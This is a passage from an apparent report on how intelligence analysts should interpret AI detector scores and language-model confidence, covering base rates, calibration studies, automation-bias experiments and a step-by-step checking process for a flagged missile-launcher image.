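All these calculations assume that the detector performs in the field as it did in testing, but the test may have been unrepresentative from the start. Developers often test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because real positives are scarce and a balanced set is convenient. On 5,000 launcher tiles and 5,000 empty ones, the detector would flag 4,500 launchers and 50 empty tiles, and its developer could truthfully report a precision of 99 per cent. In the original search, the same detector's precision is 8 per cent. An analyst who sees a high precision figure should ask how common the target was in the test.

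A detector's error rates also change with conditions. If snow or a new sensor raised the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the detector would flag about 300 empty tiles and precision would fall to 3 per cent. A drop in recall from 90 to 60 per cent would reduce precision less, to about 6 per cent, but the detector would miss four launchers instead of one.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured an effect of this kind in language models. He asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, giving them either only the documents needed for the answer or the whole collection. Every model did worse with the whole collection, by between 4 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 18 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). With the whole collection, accuracy was still at least 92 per cent on questions that needed two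 linked look-ups, but ranged from 38 to 71 per cent on those that needed five.

The study also recorded when a model had used up its search allowance and had to answer anyway. With the full folder, which is much closer to an intelligence archive than the tidy one is, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88 per cent of the time when it answered within its allowance and 44 per cent when it had to answer after the allowance ran out. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which was the case. Sánchez, a company employee and the paper's sole author, warns that some of his conclusions depend on how the software graded the answers, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general fall in accuracy.

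Deliberate deception is harder to allow for, because an opponent who learns what triggers the detector can choose the cases on which it fails. Camouflage lowers recall, and decoys cause false alarms that can also fool a human reviewer. Suppose the opponent sets out 10 decoys in the original region and the detector flags 9 of them. Precision hardly changes, because ordinary false alarms already outnumber the launchers. But when the specialist reviews the flags, she throws out the rocks and lorries and keeps the decoys, which were built to fool people too. She reports 9 launchers and 9 decoys as launchers, so half of her identifications are wrong. Tests without decoys would not reveal the problem. Hughes and colleagues left attacks on AI systems out of the scope of their British study, so their recommendations give little help with deception.

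An unfamiliar object can also receive a confident score. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from a US government laboratory, distinguish randomness in the data from gaps in a model's knowledge that more information might fill. A single score can hide both. If the picture is blurred, the analyst can ask for another. But another picture will not help if the detector was never trained on that type of vehicle, so the analyst has to ask the model owner or someone who knows the vehicle.

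### Three ways to get a confidence figure from a language model

A summary or draft usually comes without a score. The analyst or the tool's designers can obtain one in several ways, but the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

A language model computes token probabilities as it writes, one for each possible next fragment of text (a token). If a question has options A to D, software can read the probability the model gave each letter. For a short answer, the software can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "true". The method works less well for ordinary prose, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. "The unit moved on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday the unit moved" make the same claim but can have different probabilities. Many companies also withhold these probabilities from customers.

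An analyst can ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reply is more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. The reply may still carry information, but the analyst can only tell how much by comparing it with the model's past answers.

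In repeated sampling, the software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This works without access to the model's internals or a stated confidence from the model, but each extra answer takes more computing time. A model that learned a common error in training may also repeat it every time, so ten matching answers from one model do not count as ten independent sources.

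### How well stated confidence matches results

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions, after registering their plans in advance. On average the models gave their preferred answers an 88 per cent chance of being correct, but only 79 per cent were correct. Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test they guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they gave an average chance of 34 per cent, but the true figure from official life tables was under 10 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15.

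The problem persists in newer models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and to state its chances for each. They removed problems that were already solved or badly worded, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Average stated | Problems | Solved |
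|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59% | 53% | 42 | 2 |
| 60 to 69% | 62% | 19 | 1 |
| 70 to 79% | 72% | 17 | 3 |
| 80 to 89% | 83% | 8 | 3 |
| 90 to 99% | 90% | 1 | 0 |

Overall, the model's stated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it succeeded 10 per cent of the time. It would have scored better on a standard measure of forecasting error by giving 50 per cent for every problem. Its estimates were still of some use for ranking problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The study probably exaggerates the usual gap between stated confidence and success, because a model that chooses the problems on which it rates its chances highest will tend to choose ones it has overrated. The study also covers only predictions of success in one field of mathematics, which are quite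 different from confidence in a summary.

That 71 per cent measures discrimination and is fairly typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed results for factual questions and found that most fell between 70 and 85 per cent, whichever method produced the confidence figure. That is too low for discarding doubtful answers to work well. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25 per cent to 5 per cent would mean discarding more than half of its correct answers.

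Models differ widely, and a newer model is not necessarily a safer choice. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the most recent. The two best scored 0.103, about level with the single human volunteer at 0.105. The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so these rankings do not measure calibration alone.

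The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy in different systems. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez also ran, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98 per cent confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent.

None of these experiments used intelligence questions. An agency could build its own calibration table for tasks whose answers people can check, such as translating a call or extracting names from reports. It could rarely do so for questions such as whether a government intends to test a missile. Models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, so an analyst has good reason to discount a high figure on a question like the missile test, even if she cannot say by how much.

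### What readers think the model knows

A model's internal probabilities may indicate that an answer is unreliable, but the person reading the answer may not see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants did not see the model's token probabilities, which ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The estimates of people who read the model's normal explanations did so 59 to 60 per cent of the time, not much better than chance, and these people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

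Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An analyst who feels reassured by a full page of reasoning may therefore be no better able to judge whether the answer is right.

Changing the wording did help. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", then looked only at the cases in which the phrase happened to match the internal probability. In those cases participants judged the models' answers more accurately, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. The study selected these cases from existing results and did not test a working tool. It also used older models, and its participants were members of the public who knew little about the subjects.

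Trained analysts might do better because they routinely handle doubtful sources, but there is little evidence either way. Dreslin and Baweja concluded in 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts respond to uncertainty that a model reports. They proposed interviews to find out but had not yet held them.

### When a model writes "likely"

Models more often express doubt in words than in numbers, and two recent studies seem to disagree about how informative those words are. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) suggests that models and people interpret them in nearly the same way. In the study, 19 models gave each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100. The models placed the expressions in the same order as people do and usually gave slightly higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

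In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out which probability for each phrase, such as "very likely", would best predict whether a model's answer containing it was correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the probability for "almost certain" was 0.68, whereas people understand the phrase to mean 0.92. For "very likely" it was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people.

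The studies measured different things. A model can define "very likely" sensibly and still use it for answers that are often wrong. The numbers from Duan and colleagues need caution because they are fitted values for one older model on one set of questions. The value for "likely" was zero, which can hardly be the true share of "likely" answers that were correct. But the comparison shows why an analyst cannot judge how often a model is right from the words it uses to express confidence.

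This matters when an analyst edits a machine's draft. In an assessment, "likely" expresses the analyst's own judgement and has a stated range on an official scale, which a later section covers. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a note in which US intelligence agencies told readers that such judgements do not come from statistical analysis unless the text says so. If the analyst leaves the model's "likely" in place, her readers will take it for a judgement that nobody has made. She should judge the likelihood from the evidence before choosing the word.

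### The minimum facts to send with a score

Hughes and colleagues recommend model cards, which are standard records much like the label for AI products described earlier. A card describes the system in general, and an analyst with one output in front of her needs more specific information. At a minimum, she should receive:

- What the number is: a tested probability, a similarity measure, a ranking score, or a figure that a language model wrote when someone asked for it.
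- The threshold in use, with the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold.
- How common the target was in the test, and how common the agency believes it is in the material now under search.
- How often outputs with a similar score proved correct, as a count ("28 of 350") and not just a percentage.
- When the last test took place, what material it used, and whether it included attempts at deception.
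- Which other reports on the same subject drew on this system or on the same original material.
- For a language model, how the tool obtained the confidence figure, and whether the model reached a limit on searching before it answered.

If the model owner cannot supply these facts, the analyst can still use the score to decide what to look at first, but she has no grounds to treat it as a probability.

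The note on the launcher at the port could be a few lines long: "Score 0.81. In the June test on this coast, 28 of 350 flags scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 were launchers. The test included no decoys. The partner agency's bulletin relies on the same detection." If the analyst knows from other reporting that missile units use this port, the test's 8 per cent is too low a starting point, and she can raise it. She could not sensibly make that adjustment from the 0.81 alone.

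## When do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A specialist who checks the launcher detector's flags can accept a false alarm or reject a flag that marks a real launcher. The first error is typical of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Overlooking something because the machine did not flag it also counts as automation bias. Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting good outputs, algorithm aversion. An analyst shows appropriate reliance when she accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones.

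Most experiments on these errors gave short tasks to members of the public, and very few involved intelligence analysts. The results are better evidence about what makes a mistake easy or hard to catch than about how many mistakes an analyst would catch.

### People and machines together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. To compare results across different tasks, the analysis used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores:

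g = (average with AI help − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

It also includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was a decision | −0.27 |
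| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better work with AI help than without it, but on average a person and an AI together scored lower than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

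One team in the analysis ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People could improve on the AI only by changing its answers, so comparing their results with its 73 per cent shows how useful those changes were. For every 100 answers, people spoiled four more than they fixed when judging hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they spoiled when identifying birds.

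Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. The experiments did not test that explanation directly, but it can be applied to intelligence work. An imagery specialist who can recognise a launcher has a fair chance of catching a detector's false alarms, but an analyst reading a machine translation from a language she does not know is much less likely to catch an error.

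Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, using 420 papers, almost all of them different from the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

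Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Results in both analyses varied so much between experiments that an agency cannot use the averages to predict how well a particular tool will work there.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right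 or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But people were right to change a wrong answer when the advice was correct, so these figures measure the advice's influence rather than people's errors. Three-quarters of the participants also scored in roughly the bottom third of the scale for AI background, so few were near the top.

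Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer, so following the machine may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. A trained imagery specialist would usually have more reason to rely on her own judgement.

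A later study tested people more like those who would do this work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the survey group 18 per cent.

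Cadets also paid more attention than the young members of the public to how well the adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The young members of the public responded almost equally to both levels of testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' result, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy and volunteered in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for that gap in skill, but not for all the other ways in which people who choose a military career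 differ from the public.

### Rejecting good outputs

If an agency worries only about automation bias, its analysts may disregard good information. In the fake-review experiment, people would have scored four points higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. The −0.54 in the table suggests that this is common when the AI outperforms the person.

Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure how often people rejected right advice, and report almost identical rates for cadets (44 per cent of trials) and the public (45 per cent). They conclude that whatever made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow right advice. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to what one would expect if it had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If it did, a participant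 who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting right advice. The 44 and 45 per cent are therefore weak evidence of aversion. The comparison on wrong advice does not have this problem, because a person could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a right answer.

Rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one have both cost lives in military operations. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of rejecting a correct output, because the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian. Dreslin and Baweja put more weight on the crew's conflicting information, with officers reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship while its transponder indicated a commercial flight. In 2003, failures in the automated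 tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn point out that established practice had favoured the automatic settings.

### Explanations and wrong advice

The explanations described earlier, such as highlighted words and written reasons, are supposed to help people see when a system is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other.

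Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people after screening. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw its main reasons 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

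That result combines two effects that roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more likely to agree with it, which helped them when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person worked no better than the AI's own on the reviews. On the logic questions, where a person had written all the explanations, they did not beat showing the AI's confidence alone. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better on the AI's mistakes. Most people could already spot those mistakes without help, and they may have learned to trust the AI less.

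AutoAnalysis reports a more encouraging result, that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but it measured the gain against people working alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that only persuades her to agree more often will raise her score without helping her catch any of the AI's mistakes.

Explanations that make checking easy can help people catch mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five experiments in which 731 online participants had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It also highlighted a path to the exit for some participants, and that path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

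In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated effect was 1.74 on the scale of the paper's statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76), so its direction is clearer than its practical size. When the AI wrote out the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", it helped no more than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

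Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By this reasoning, an analyst who accepts a summary without opening its sources may be responding to a deadline rather than being lazy or gullible, since opening twenty reports takes nearly as long as writing the summary herself.

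Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether they describe the machine's reasoning faithfully. They listed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such an improvement. The match is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations were verifiable. But the maze experiments, which directly varied how easy the answer was to check, support the same conclusion.

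An analyst can check a citation by opening it, much as she could check a highlighted path through a maze by following it. A list of the features that raised a ship's smuggling score does not give her a similar way to check the score. Even a good explanation may let her confirm an answer but not rule it out. Fok and Weld note that if the AI's path runs through a wall, its route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit.

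### Deciding first and waiting

If people agree with a machine too readily, an obvious remedy is to have them reach their own view before they see its answer. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which an explanation shown too early pulled people towards the AI's answer. We cannot tell from the aircraft experiments how well deciding first works, because every participant did it. It is not a complete remedy, though, since the young members of the public in those experiments still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

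Delaying the machine's answer or explanation is a milder version. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on such "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people stop and think. The features made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose it is right 80 times in 100, and a delay leads people to correct an extra 20 per cent of its wrong answers. That gains four answers in every 100. If the delay also leads them to replace an extra 5 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones, it loses four and achieves nothing. In general, a remedy improves accuracy only if

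share of outputs that are wrong × extra wrong outputs corrected > share that are right × extra right outputs spoiled

The more accurate the system, the less harm a remedy can do to good outputs before the remedy stops being worthwhile. An agency would also have to weigh the two kinds of error by their consequences, since missing a launcher may matter far more than following up a false alarm.

The time this rule takes depends on how many items it covers. If the specialist in the earlier example spent 30 seconds recording her own view of each of the 109 flagged tiles before seeing the detector's score, she would add about 55 minutes to the job. Doing the same for all 10,000 tiles would take more than 83 hours, and the detector would no longer save her any work. Deciding first is practical for items that someone was going to examine anyway. It cannot catch mistakes in items that nobody examines,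 such as the launcher in an unopened tile or the report that triage software ranked 900th.

### Showing uncertainty and training people

Showing a system's confidence takes almost no time, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did well, but no group saw its answers without the confidence, so it is unclear from this study how much the confidence contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that showing confidence made no significant difference.

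More specific warnings may work better. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues in which an AI assistant marked the cases likely to divide experts and gave arguments for each side. Expert users reviewed a larger share of these cases than they did with an ordinary assistant, though the quality of the arguments affected how accurately they corrected the AI's labels. Another study in the same review found that people lost less trust after an AI's mistake if the AI had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. Such disclosure could keep an analyst from abandoning a useful tool after one bad output.

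People's opinions of these features are a poor guide to whether they work. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the AI helpful when it came with human-written explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence, but they were no more accurate with the explanations. An agency that chose between the two designs by surveying its analysts might therefore gain no accuracy, and the earlier experiment on forcing functions suggests that analysts could reject a design that works.

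The cadet study comes closest of these experiments to testing training, but it did not assign anyone to be trained. A proper test would train some analysts and not others, then count both the wrong outputs they accepted and the right ones they rejected. Without the second count, training that only made analysts suspicious of everything would look like a success.

Experience with a good system may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for analysts, they will become more likely to miss an error as their tools improve.

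### What is known about intelligence professionals

The best-known field research is about trust. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) used the critical incident technique, which asks people to describe particular events from their own work in detail. They looked for the factors present when intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI tool. This method can uncover influences that nobody would think to include in an experiment with mazes. But it relies on memory, so it misses errors that people never noticed. The study also measured trust rather than accuracy, so it cannot show whether an analyst who lost trust in a tool was right to.

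MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, published *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* in 2023. Citing work by Dorton and Harper, the paper says that people will refuse to use a tool they distrust, or find ways around it, however well it performs. If analysts can avoid a tool, a delay or an extra form may lead them to go back to working without it, or to use a less suitable tool without these drawbacks.

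Direct tests of professionals are few and small. The experiment with Pan, described earlier, had ten participants and could not measure accuracy. Dreslin and Baweja also cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues that presented uncertainty to intelligence analysts in words and in pictures. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but their responses were inconsistent in every format.

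The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn, Bansal and colleagues, and Vasconcelos and colleagues used lay participants. The cadets were future officers, not analysts, and the two large analyses mix doctors, students and online workers. AutoAnalysis adds recent evidence on generative AI, but its averages do not separate out experts who checked a language model's work for mistakes. None of these studies can show how often an analyst would accept a false claim in a machine's summary.

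It is unclear whether analysts would do better or worse than the public. They know their subject, they are used to doubting sources, and their mistakes have consequences. AutoAnalysis found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. But an analyst may handle hundreds of outputs a day, some of which she cannot check. The laboratory tasks also had answers that researchers knew and participants could often verify within a minute, while an analyst may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right, or never find out.

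The aircraft experiments also could not measure the errors of omission that matter most in triage, which are failures to act when a system raises no alert. Every participant had an aircraft to look at, and the machine either gave advice or gave none. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

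## How should the analytic process be arranged?

Many safeguards against machine error work only at a particular point in the analysis. An analyst cannot form her own view of an image after she has seen the machine's answer, and a reviewer cannot judge a search if nobody wrote down where it stopped. The nine steps below put the safeguards in a workable order. The steps follow from the analytic standards and from the experiments on how people catch mistakes, but none of those experiments tested the whole sequence.

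| Step | Who acts | What goes on record | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the tool for a stated use | Model owner | Permitted use, test results, date of the next test | Using a tool on material that nobody tested it on |
| 2. Describe its limits on one page | Model owner | The version of the page that the analyst received | Reading a score as a probability |
| 3. Form a provisional view | Analyst | A sentence or two, with the time | Agreeing with the machine because it answered first |
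| 4. Show the output | Software | The exact output, with the version and settings | Later confusion about what the machine produced |
| 5. Check the original material | Analyst | Which images, recordings or passages she opened | False detections, invented details, lost caveats |
| 6. Seek independent evidence | Analyst | Each source, and anything it shares with the system | Counting one error twice |
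| 7. Test rival hypotheses | Analyst | The alternatives, and the evidence that separates them | Misinterpreting something that is really there |
| 8. Accept or reject the output | Analyst | The decision, the reasons and anything left unchecked | Accepting by default or rejecting by habit |
| 9. Review the result | A colleague who did not do the work | The reviewer's questions and any changes | Gaps that the analyst cannot see in her own reasoning |

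### One flagged tile, step by step

Before anyone looks at the port, the model owner approves the launcher detector for choosing which tiles a specialist should open. The approval does not cover counting launchers or reporting one that no specialist has examined. Approval for "imagery analysis" would allow all three uses, but the detector's flags are right only 8 per cent of the time, so it is suitable only for choosing tiles.

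The specialist receives a page with the minimum facts about the detector's scores. The page should also show some of the detector's known mistakes, because she will probably remember a picture of a crane carrier marked as a launcher better than a false-positive rate.

The software then puts the port tile in her queue without the box or the score, and she writes: "Long vehicle, tube-shaped load. Launcher or crane carrier, probably the carrier." The evidence for deciding before seeing the detector's output is mixed, as the previous section explained. If she knows that every tile in the queue was flagged, her view is not fully independent of the detector. The agency can reduce this problem by mixing in unflagged tiles. Reviewing forty of them at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes.

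She sees the box and the 0.81 only at this point. The software saves both, along with the detector's version and threshold. For a language model, the record would also need the prompt and the exact text that the analyst supplied. Daniel Suitor, who works for a company that supplies AI to intelligence agencies, makes this point in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. Without that record, a reviewer would not know what an analyst left out when she pasted the body of a report into an AI system.

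Next, the specialist opens the full-resolution photograph and last week's picture of the same quay. The vehicle is not in the earlier picture and has no visible lifting gear, so she now thinks it is more likely to be a launcher. In her report, she tells the all-source analyst that a detector flagged the tile, that she examined the photograph herself, and why she changed her mind.

The all-source analyst looks for evidence that depends on neither the detector nor the photograph. A partner agency's bulletin mentions a launcher at the port, but it relies on the same detection, so she sets it aside. In an intercepted call, a port official arranges extra guards for the quay. That is a separate source, though she asks a linguist to replay the recording because software translated it. She then compares the evidence with three explanations:

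| Evidence | Launcher | Crane carrier | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's flag | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Long vehicle with a tube-shaped load | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No visible lifting gear | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Extra guards on the quay | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Warm engine in a thermal image (requested) | Would fit | Would fit | Would fit poorly |

The flag and the vehicle's shape fit all three explanations, so they do not help her choose. The missing lifting gear and the guards count against a crane carrier. Nothing yet counts against a decoy, because a government that wanted to fool foreign satellites might guard a fake launcher too. Without the table, she might have thought she had a strong case for a launcher because all four pieces of evidence fit one.

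Her record could read, "Accepted that the vehicle may be a launcher. Did not use 0.81 as a probability. Excluded the partner's bulletin (same detection). Have not ruled out a decoy; thermal image requested." Her reasons for rejecting an output matter just as much, because the model owner can later check whether she was right. An agency that records only acceptances cannot learn how often its analysts discard good outputs.

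Suitor wants a similar record, covering what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected, to stay attached to the work whenever it changes hands. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, goes further. It observes that rival hypotheses and doubts about sources are usually left out of issued assessments, and argues that the full record of the reasoning should be the main product. This is the opinion of practitioners who build such programmes, but an agency can keep the record for its reviewers without accepting their whole argument.

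A reviewer who starts with the finished conclusion may defer to the analyst, just as an analyst may defer to a machine, so he should first look at the evidence and the list of alternatives. He can then compare the analyst's provisional view with the final judgement and ask what changed it. If only the detector's score changed it, the judgement rests on the machine, even if the draft gives other reasons. He should not rely on the same detector to check her work, since it would produce the same result.

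All these steps begin with an output, so they offer little protection against a launcher that the detector missed. Randomly sampling unflagged tiles helps only a little. In the original search, the missed launcher was in one of 9,891 unflagged tiles, so a specialist who opened 300 of them at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The model owner can help more by testing how many launchers the detector misses before approving it, and analysts can help more by following up leads from other sources. If an informant mentions a launcher at another quay, someone should open the tile for that quay even if it is unflagged.

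### How much checking an output needs

An agency cannot put every output through nine steps, so the amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how far the judgement relies on the output. The analyst can test that reliance by setting the output aside and asking whether she would still write the same judgement.

| Use of the port flag | If the flag is wrong | Reasonable checking |
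|---|---|---|
| Deciding which tile to open next | The specialist wastes half a minute | Occasional tests by the model owner |
| One detail in a routine report, with other evidence of missile units at the port | The agency corrects a detail | Open the photograph, note shared sources, ordinary review |
| The only evidence for warning a minister of a missile test | The government may act against another state on a false belief | All nine steps, a second specialist who has not seen the first one's view, and a new image if time allows |

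The same flag can move down this table without anyone deciding that it should. A specialist notes it in a routine report, another analyst quotes the report, and a few weeks later the flag is the main support for a warning. The checks that were adequate for the routine report are not enough for the warning. Whoever uses an output for a more serious purpose has to go back to the record and complete the steps that a colleague reasonably skipped.

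Under time pressure, the analyst should drop the slowest steps first. Suppose a minister's office wants an answer about the port in ten minutes. The approval and the page of limits already exist, so they take no time. The provisional view takes half a minute. Instead of searching for new sources, the analyst can quickly check whether the reports she already has share an origin, and she can consider one plausible alternative instead of completing the table of hypotheses. She can give her reasons in one line and leave the full review until after she has answered. But someone must still open the photograph, and the answer must tell the minister what nobody has checked. If the later review changes the judgement, the agency sends a correction.

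People who work on intelligence disagree about how well formal methods suit fast work. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that the US Army is wrong to think analytic standards are incompatible with the pace of local operations, because the principles behind them apply anywhere and reduce the biases of intuition. Dstl's guide is more favourable to intuition. It describes research on firefighters and surgeons, who recognise an emergency as similar to one they have met before and imagine how a response would turn out, without comparing a list of options. It also points out that a soldier facing a raised gun has no time to disprove the hypothesis that the enemy will shoot, and warns that too much attention to bias can leave analysts doubting their own sound interpretations.

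Both positions are reasonable for different parts of the launcher case. A specialist who has examined hundreds of launchers, and later learned which identifications were right, has good reason to trust her first impression of a vehicle, but much less if the vehicle is a new type or a decoy made to mislead specialists. The all-source analyst has even less reason to trust her intuition about what the government intends, because she may rarely have learned whether similar judgements were right.

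### Does checking use up the time saved?

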